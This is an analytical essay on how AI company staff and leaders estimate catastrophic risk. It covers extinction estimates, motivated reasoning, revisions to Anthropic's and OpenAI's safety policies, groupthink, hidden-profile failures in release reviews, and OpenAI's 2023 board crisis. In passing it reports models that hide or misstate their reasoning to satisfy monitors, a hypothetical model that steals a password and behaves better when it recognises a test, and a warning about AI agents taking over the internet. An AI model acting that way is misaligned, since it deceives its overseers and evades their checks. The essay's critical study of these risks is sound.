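AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by giving different respondents different versions of its question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that one version in 2023 asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment. Another asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. But the median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the first. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of respondents giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

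Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% from an audience at Harvard that answered a lightly adapted version of the general question. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject. They also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later.

Individuals' estimates are even harder to compare, because each person chooses which question to answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a wider existential catastrophe.

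| Person | Position | Chance of extinction or "doom" | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment, Anthropic | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
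| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% | None reported |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 20% | None reported |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly chief AI scientist, Meta | Under 0.01% | None reported |

Hubinger published his estimate on X, where he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The figures for Irving and Williams come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Those for Amodei and Musk come from Holod's *СМИ* (2025), which relays an Axios article.

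Converting the estimates to yearly rates shows how much their time limits matter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the concept of a hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is constant, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Williams's overall figure is seven times as large as Hubinger's, but his yearly risk is about 30 times as large. Some of that difference comes from his condition that nobody regulates or slows down.

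Nobody can check these numbers against a past frequency. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, we can count how often it rained. Human extinction has no such record, and we would expect to see survival whether the chance had been 0.01% or 20%. Under Laplace's law of succession, the chance of a first event in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* periods without one. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), naively applying this formula to extinction gives at most about 1% for a century. That estimate is based on humanity's past centuries, almost all of which had no AI.

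In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% estimate as a measurement. It applies equally to LeCun's 0.01%, so it gives a company no reason to assume the risk is small.

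### Staff and executives

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released, Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026). She cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that some models hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

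An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the article names no employees and includes no response from executives to the charge about profits. Outsiders also cannot examine the unreleased models.

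An executive who is out of touch misjudges the risk, while one who knowingly puts profits first has a high tolerance for risks that fall on others. Amodei's public statements don't suggest that he thinks the danger is small. His published range of 10% to 25% includes figures like Hubinger's, and Cyprus Mail reports that in September he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but express fear elsewhere. If he is right, some executives are more aware of the risk than their press statements suggest.

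Staff and executives might judge a particular model differently because they have different information. A researcher may have watched the model deceive its monitors, while an executive has read a summary with a failure rate. This description-experience gap doesn't establish whose estimate is more accurate, since the researcher may overweight a recent shock. But if different information is the cause, executives who read the same test records should move closer to the researchers' estimates.

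A safety researcher's job is to find faults, while a chief executive must also consider customers, investors and rivals, so the two could agree on how likely harm is and still disagree about a release. When OpenAI launched Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable. OpenAI seems to have accepted that uncertainty rather than overlooked it, although it may have thought its safeguards were enough.

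Safety staff and executives could also disagree about risk before they start work, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom apply to a safety team. Later, a financial stake in a launch may lower someone's estimate of the danger.

Finally, the gap may be smaller than Axios's sources suggest. Even if 30 of them worked at Anthropic, they would be fewer than 1% of its 5,300 employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research have a similar weakness. According to Smartmania, Palisade found its 12 current and former company employees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. Reuters had also heard of growing unease among staff at both companies in September, according to Cyprus Mail. That makes it less likely that Axios found only a few isolated critics, but it doesn't show how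 common their view is.

An anonymous survey of all staff, including executives, could test these explanations. Respondents would estimate the chance of a defined harm within a fixed period and, separately, give the highest chance at which they would still release the model. They would also state their role and whether they had read the test records themselves. If researchers and executives who had read the same records gave similar estimates but different limits, they would be disagreeing about how much risk to accept, which more testing would not resolve.

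## Motivated reasoning and the case for building what one fears

A financial stake can lower someone's estimate of a danger through motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by different standards depending on whether one wants its conclusion to be true. The standard account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda argued that people search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they have considered real reasons.

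In one of Kunda's experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no difference among men, whom the article did not threaten.

Suppose a chief executive receives two reports on a new model, each based on 40 tests. She accepts the one that concludes the model is safe, but asks a second team to repeat the work behind the one that concludes it is dangerous. She is not lying, because she believes what she then tells the board. But her errors all favour release, whereas ordinary errors fall in both directions. If she had treated the two reports alike, any change of mind would have been honest updating, even if her new view happened to suit her. The test for motivated reasoning is whether equally good evidence for the unwelcome conclusion would have changed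 her mind as much.

### Experiments on people who were paid to be accurate

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews the best-known experiments. Pairs of students read the same file, based on a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and guessed what a judge would award. They earned a small bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the judge's figure. Although the bonus gave both sides a reason to set their roles aside when guessing, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the drivers'. Their fair settlements were on average about $17,700 higher.

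In a later version, some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the file and writing down their estimates. 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their sides from the start. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading. At an AI company, almost everyone who reads a test report already knows which result would be good for the company.

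*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, studied people whose job is to be neutral. Participants valued a fictional company as its buyer, its seller, or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors' public valuations favoured their clients, and so did their private ones, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. This suggests that the auditors believed their own figures. In an experiment of the same design, which Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described in Harvard Business Review in 2002, the sellers' auditors gave private estimates 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. The same article reports a study of 139 professional auditors, who judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. They were on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company itself had hired them.

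Nobody in these experiments had much money at stake, and the professionals were only imagining their clients. A real auditor can lose her licence, which might make her more careful, but a real client also pays far more than a researcher does, which might make her more biased. The experiments show that a role is enough to bias sincere judgement, but they don't measure how large the bias is among people who own millions of dollars in shares.

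### Commitment to an earlier choice

People may also want to believe that a past decision was right. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a company's financial vice president. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the others learned that someone else had already chosen. All then read how the division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million on average. The other three groups each gave the division chosen earlier an average of less than $10 million.

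Other researchers have had mixed results. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 people, but a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that, on average, people escalate more when they were responsible for the original decision. The effect is probably real, but Staw's figures are not a reliable estimate of its size.

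Frontier AI companies are not failing commercially, so Staw's experiment is a poor match for their founders' financial situation. It would be a better match for a founder who started a company to make AI safer and then saw evidence that the company was making AI more dangerous, because the founder would have to judge evidence about their own choice.

### "Better us than them"

People who feared advanced AI founded several of the companies that now build it. They usually justify this by arguing that somebody will build the technology anyway, that a company at the frontier can influence how safely others build it, that their own company is more careful than whoever would take its place, and that its entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

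In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, says a person is racing when she does something that would otherwise be bad for other people because she thinks the world is better off if she wins. This definition matches the argument for building what one fears.

Suppose advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if a careless company leads its development and 12% if a more careful new company does. If the new company's entry changes who leads in one case out of four, it reduces the risk by a quarter of 8 percentage points, or 2 points. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, and this adds 3 points, the overall risk rises by 1 point. Now suppose the founder's estimates are each slightly biased in her favour, so that she thinks entry changes the leader in one case out of three, her company's lead would lower the risk by 10 points, and the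 hurry adds only 2. Entry then appears to reduce the risk by about 1.3 points. Nobody can measure any of these three numbers, so modest bias in each is enough to reverse the answer. If nobody else would have built the technology, the right comparison is with no risk, and the company has added the full 12%.

The case for building a technology one fears depends partly on the claim that it is inevitable. Amodei relies on this claim when he refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the technology was not inevitable at the time. She reports that even Google did not commit fully to very large language models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A defender can reply that several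 companies now have such models, so one company's departure would no longer stop their development. That is a good reason for an existing company to stay, but a weaker defence of having entered, because the early entrants helped create the competitors they now cite.

The evidence for influence is better. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that Californian, New York and European rules now require such documents. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that a company can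 set an example from second place. The idea behind safety frameworks came from METR, which does not build frontier models. Anthropic could answer that METR's proposal needed a company to try it first, and that some safety research requires access to the most capable models.

It is harder to know whether a company is more careful than the one that would replace it. Students in Babcock and Loewenstein's study read identical files and still favoured their own side, and employees comparing their company with a rival know far more about their own. Saunders thinks that some companies would be more responsible than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and may change. Still, some company must be the most careful, and its staff would be right to say so. Amodei offers past sacrifices as evidence, writing that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial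 lead". thezvi agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

Anthropic's founders have an awkward history on speed. Hao writes that Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for scaling up its language models as fast as possible while delaying their release, so that OpenAI would have a lead and time to make them safe. The result, GPT-3, led researchers at rival companies to ask for similar resources. The reply is that rivals now spend so much that one more careful company adds little to the pace, and that a company with a lead can use it to work on safety. The second point depends on the company actually slowing down when it is ahead.

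### When a convenient argument may still be true

The case for building what one fears allows people to do interesting, well-paid work that they also consider dangerous. That gives them a motive to accept the argument, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't show that it is wrong. A drug company's owner also has a financial motive to believe that her drug works, and it may still work.

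A company leader's belief in the case for building what she fears is weak evidence that the case is right. If leaders would accept it 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, learning that they accept it should move an undecided person only from 50% to 54%. Any further confidence has to come from the argument's premises.

Motives are also mixed. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so his shares cannot have caused his fear of AI, though they could have influenced his decision to build it. Critics have motives too, since someone who resigned in protest would like to have been right.

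Better signs of motivated reasoning are uneven standards of evidence, thresholds that people change when they would constrain a decision, and no stated condition for stopping. An honest person may show one of these signs for a good reason. Saunders asks anyone in a race to write down when they would stop, to examine costs and benefits with equal rigour, and to include decision-makers who don't have vast wealth or power at stake. He also wants a wide margin for error. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not be enough for him, though benefits 10 times as large might be.

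### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's safety framework is a good place to look for these signs because the company publishes each version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

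| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures, or withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Must delay a "highly capable" model only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| A competitor is careless | May lower its own safeguards if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act | No duty to delay; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on competitors' risks |
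| What counts as adequate | Set standards for each level of danger, with the higher levels still undefined | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| What the public sees | Summaries of reports when a model comes out | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that total risk depends on what every company does. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its announcement also says that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also says that governments have been slow to act, and that the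 strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but says it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

Critics saw a company dropping a promise as it became harder to keep. Semafor's headline in February 2026 was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed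 out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The warning is in a footnote to version 2.2, so the reasoning predates 2026. The footnote also meant the pledge had never been as firm as its opening lines suggested.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of the old thresholds. Crossing it would not have forced a pause. At that threshold, the old policy required a level of security that Anthropic had introduced in May 2025, plus a written case that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. The more demanding requirements came at higher levels, and Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching them. Changing a rule in advance is more honest than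 breaking it later, but a company might also do it to avoid a demanding rule it saw coming. The timing is consistent with either motive.

Thresholds kept changing afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records four revisions between April and July, which loosened the policy in some ways and tightened it in others. For new biological weapons, the February text covered a model that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold is now harder to meet in that the model must be able to replace scarce expert knowledge, but easier in that the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19. For automated research, one test is now whether progress has doubled, partly because of automation. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year of doubled progress must multiply it by 81. Anthropic decided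 in July that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. That narrows the rule, although the company's reason, that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, is plausible. In April it had also tightened oversight by letting the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

The policy is most clearly uneven in the evidence it requires for delaying and for continuing. Anthropic must delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, or "strong evidence" that every such competitor is being careful. Neither condition applies in a close race with one careless rival, which Anthropic thinks is likely. Anthropic supports its claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe with a general argument, but doesn't estimate how much less safe. If it relies on competitors'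 risks to justify continuing, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits and report what it has done to promote regulation. But version 3.0 sets no level of danger at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic can still choose to stop. By July it had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the rules do not cover. In November, besides postponing its next model by six weeks, it paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly. They are the best evidence against the view that the company rewrote its policy simply to avoid ever slowing down. But Amodei announced them 11 days after the stock market listing, so they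 don't show what Anthropic would have done while its staff's pay still depended on that listing.

Anthropic has also met at least one of the voluntary goals that replaced its firm commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. The company had been only moderately confident of success when it set the goal.

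### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other company has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

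Saunders describes an earlier argument at OpenAI about a similar question. The first draft of the framework did not say whether the company would release a model at the "Critical" level. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they could not imagine a situation where they would want to. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such models unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. The 2025 clause partly reopens the question for cases where a rival has moved first.

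OpenAI wrote the clause more than a year before it judged Astra to be at the Critical level, which counts against the suspicion that it moved a threshold to release a particular model. The clause's trigger is also stricter than the one in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival. If the rival's filters stop 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's could drop from 95% to 60% and still stop more. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, so outsiders could at least compare the evidence it accepted that a rival was careless with the evidence it normally requires before calling its own model dangerous.

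## Groupthink and other failures of group decisions

A safety committee can correct one member's motivated reasoning if the others read the evidence differently and speak up. In his 1971 article *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis examined several disastrous decisions in which groups of able American leaders failed to correct one another. One was the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles. President Kennedy's advisers were among the most talented people in government, but none questioned the planners' belief that a surprise attack by obsolete bombers would destroy Cuba's air force.

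In his 1972 book, Janis defined groupthink as how members of cohesive groups think when their "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". In his theory, which he revised in 1982, certain conditions make members seek agreement, which produces recognisable symptoms. These symptoms lead to defects in the decision that make failure more likely.

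### The parts of Janis's theory

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the whole chain. The main condition is cohesion, meaning that members are attached to the group and want to stay in it. Janis thought that groupthink could not occur without cohesion, but that cohesion alone would not cause it. Four faults in how the group works make it more likely:

- The group has little contact with outsiders.
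- Its leader promotes a preferred option.
- It has no methodical procedure for comparing options.
- Its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs.

Two features of the situation also contribute: an outside threat with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, and a temporary loss of self-esteem caused by recent failures, a task that seems too hard, or a choice in which every option seems immoral. Janis's 1972 version included only cohesion and the first three faults. He added the rest later, partly after studying how President Nixon's circle covered up the Watergate burglary.

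Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who objects, keep their own doubts quiet, and mistake each other's silence for agreement. Some also become what he called "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information.

Several of these symptoms appear in Janis's account of Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised Kennedy. Schlesinger wrote a memo with strong objections to the invasion but said little at the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told him the president had made up his mind and asked him not to push it any further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, knew that three officials outside the group also objected, but did not tell the group. At the most important meeting, the president asked his advisers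 in turn for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger.

A group affected by groupthink makes decisions with seven typical defects. It considers few options and gives little thought to its objectives. It doesn't re-examine the option it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It seeks little information, favours the facts that suit its choice, and makes no plan in case things go wrong.

Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, quotes Janis as writing in 1989 that an investigator must find practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects, before calling a decision groupthink. Many later writers have used the word for any excessive desire to agree, or for whatever a group did before a bad outcome. Under that last definition, every bad group decision is groupthink, so using the word doesn't explain why a decision went wrong.

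### How well the theory holds up

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues carried out the most ambitious test of groupthink on real decisions, according to Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998). They studied ten historical cases, including the seven on which Janis had based his theory. For each case, they sorted a standard set of statements about group behaviour by how well each one fitted historians' accounts. They then compared the result with the patterns that groupthink and careful deliberation should each produce.

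The comparison matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases, five as groupthink and two as careful. But a statistical model supported only part of the causal chain. Faults in the group's structure and procedure were strongly linked to seeking agreement, which was linked to the symptoms and then to the defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to seeking agreement. Careful groups can fail too. President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 failed badly but did not fit the groupthink pattern.

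All of these accounts came from people who knew how the decisions had turned out, and historians may describe a group as closed-minded partly because it failed. Aldag and Fuller made a related objection to James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer's study of the Challenger launch. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official report on the accident and found that twice as many fitted groupthink as contradicted it. The study had no successful launch for comparison, so nobody can tell whether that ratio is unusual. The official report also contained nothing about whether the group was cohesive.

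Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers assign the conditions before they know the result. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found the most consistent results for leadership. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders pressed for their own solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had stated early, even though their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did with theirs. The one exception was a study in which groups with directive leaders considered more options.

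The evidence on procedure is thinner. Of four studies, one found no effect and another found an effect only after the researchers regrouped their data. In a study that was not designed to test groupthink, groups that had to agree unanimously made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

Experiments have given little support to the idea that cohesion harms group decisions. In Leana's study, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with those they know. A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues, covering nine laboratory studies, found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though it found signs of harm in large groups held together by personal liking rather than by commitment to the task. Most of these experiments used students who had just met, so they may not have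 created the kind of loyalty Janis had in mind.

Aldag is harsher about the theory as a whole. He describes a 2000 experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two of them and were significantly in the opposite direction for seven.

In 2005, Robert Baron proposed a different revision, arguing that the symptoms are real but occur in far more groups than Janis believed, including ordinary ones that face no crisis. In his version, the symptoms require only that people identify with the group, know what it expects them to think, and feel unsure of their own judgement. This would explain why investigators easily find the symptoms in failed groups, and why cohesion predicts little. It would also make the symptoms less useful as a diagnosis, because successful groups would have them too. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*,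 counts 24 variables in the original model and judges that experiments have adequately tested only a few.

The most relevant evidence for AI companies is *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998), a study of the leadership of seven Fortune 500 companies. Successful teams showed some supposed signs of groupthink, such as cohesion and strong, opinionated leaders. Some failing teams argued until they split into factions.

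A leader who announces the answer before the discussion is a better warning sign of groupthink than a close-knit leadership, which is not a warning sign by itself. Such an announcement could easily happen at OpenAI, where the executive who makes the final decision on a release also appoints the committee that advises on it. Leana's result suggests that if that executive named a launch date before the committee met, members might recommend the launch despite private doubts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that when employees raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, Altman told them they did not "get to weigh in" on military operations, but this is not evidence that he steers the safety committee.

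### Other ways to agree and be wrong

Suppose a committee of five votes unanimously to release a dangerous model. Groupthink could produce that vote, but so could several other processes. Telling them apart requires knowing what each member thought before and after the meeting.

Group members who vote for a release they still privately oppose are showing conformity, a change in what people say or do to match the group. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth in length. When everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time. A silent doubter may also wrongly believe that nobody shares the doubt, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

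Janis thought that in groupthink, members of a cohesive group feel secure enough to speak, but have absorbed the group's position so deeply that they stop criticising it even in their own minds. However, Clark McCauley's reanalysis, which Esser describes, found that two of Janis's own cases, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, involved people who agreed in public and disagreed in private. Schlesinger is an obvious example. The distinction affects the remedy, because a secret ballot would reveal doubts like Schlesinger's but wouldn't help if members had none.

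In group polarisation, discussion moves members' private views further in the direction they already leaned, even if nobody suppresses a doubt. If the five members' estimates of the risk of disaster averaged 2% before the discussion, below the limit of 3%, they might average 1% afterwards. Most members started out favouring release, so they would have heard mostly arguments for it, and some might have wanted to seem at least as confident as their colleagues. The same process would make a cautious committee more cautious.

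In shared selection, the members agreed before they joined because the company hired selectively. Better discussion would not help much, since none of them has a different view to contribute, so the company would have to change whom it appoints.

### Facts that only one reviewer knows

Groups can also fail because they don't pool what they know. In a hidden profile, members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each of them holds alone. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) notes that the participants don't realise they hold different information, so they have no particular reason to ask for it.

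For example, three reviewers must decide whether to release a model. They all know the same three reassuring facts, and each also knows one worrying fact from her own work. They give each reassuring fact 4 points and each worrying fact −5 points, and favour release if the total is positive.

| Fact about the model | Who knows it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It passed the standard hacking tests | All three | +4 |
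| It refuses harmful requests as reliably as the last model | All three | +4 |
| Customers in a trial reported no problems | All three | +4 |
| It stole a password during one very long test | Hacking tester | −5 |
| It behaves better when it recognises a test | Behaviour researcher | −5 |
| The monitoring software loses records of long sessions | Monitoring engineer | −5 |

Before the meeting, each reviewer adds 12 and −5, gets +7, and favours release. With all six facts the total is 12 − 15, or −3, so they should delay. If only two of the worrying facts come up, the reviewer who holds the third knows all six facts and votes to delay. Her colleagues each have a total of +2 and outvote her. The committee reaches the right decision only if all three come up.

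This is less likely than it sounds. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact that all three know then has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of coming up. A fact that only one knows has a 40% chance, and the chance that all three worrying facts come up is about 6% (0.4³). Even if each reviewer mentioned 80% of what she knew, all three facts would come up only about half the time. The reviewers tend to discuss what they have in common, even though none of them is afraid to speak or wants the others to agree.

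Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the original experiment in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. That fell to 18% when the researchers split the information so that each member saw only some of the candidate's strengths, a setup called a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information, and they discussed shared facts far more than unshared ones.

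This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for groupthink, and the failure is easy to imagine at a company where separate teams test for hacking, biological weapons and deception. Unlike the participants in the experiments, real safety reviewers usually know one another's specialisms, so they know whom to ask, and they can read each other's reports. But a summary for executives can recreate the problem if it keeps the results every team agrees on and leaves out one tester's odd observation.

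### When sharing makes a group stop looking

Sharing everything also has a risk, which *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) demonstrated with a hiring game. Ten managers repeatedly chose which of ten groups of job candidates to hire from, and learned each time whether the hire had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's. The researchers ran the game with a simulation of perfectly rational learners, with AI agents, and with 2,000 people recruited online.

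When one group of candidates really was better, people who saw everyone's results earned 17% more than those who saw only their own. When all the groups were equally good, sharing results did not improve performance, but it made the managers converge. In more than 78% of the games played by people, one group received over half of the hires in the last round. All ten managers saw the same few early successes, mistook luck for evidence, and stopped trying the other groups before they could learn that those were just as good. The rational simulation showed the same pattern, so the pattern does not require prejudice, fear or poor reasoning. A later version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, reports the same result for hiring professionals.

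The same thing could happen when a company looks for faults in a model. Suppose ten testers can each use any of ten methods, which are equally good at finding faults but find different ones. If one method happens to find two faults in the first week and everyone hears about it, most testers may switch to it, and faults that only the other methods would reveal could survive until release. Convergence would do harm here, unlike in the hiring game, where the options were interchangeable. Nobody has run this experiment on safety testing, and a manager could avoid the problem by assigning the methods in advance.

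### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision without telling the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair. Over the next few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

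At least four motives could explain why more than nine in ten employees signed a letter, though such agreement looks like either devotion or groupthink.

Loyalty to Altman is the simplest reason staff might have signed the letter. The best evidence is that three senior researchers resigned on the Friday night, before there was a letter to sign and before they could know what others would do. But they may equally have been angry about how the board had acted, since it gave staff almost no explanation.

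Conformity probably led some employees to sign. Colleagues could see who had signed, and Business Insider reported the following month that some employees had felt pressure to do so. The total rose from about 500 to more than 700 in a day, which could be because people were influenced by their colleagues' signatures or because some had been asleep when the first signatures were collected.

Signing the letter out of fear that the company would collapse could look just like conformity from outside. Once 500 colleagues have threatened to leave, an employee who refuses to sign risks being left at an empty company. She might prefer OpenAI under a new chief executive and still sign, because that option no longer exists. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the four directors who had removed Altman, but three days later he signed the letter and wrote publicly that he regretted his part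 and wanted to reunite the company. Devotion to Altman does not easily explain his signature. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that one of his earlier memos listed "Lying" as the first item in a pattern of behaviour by Altman.

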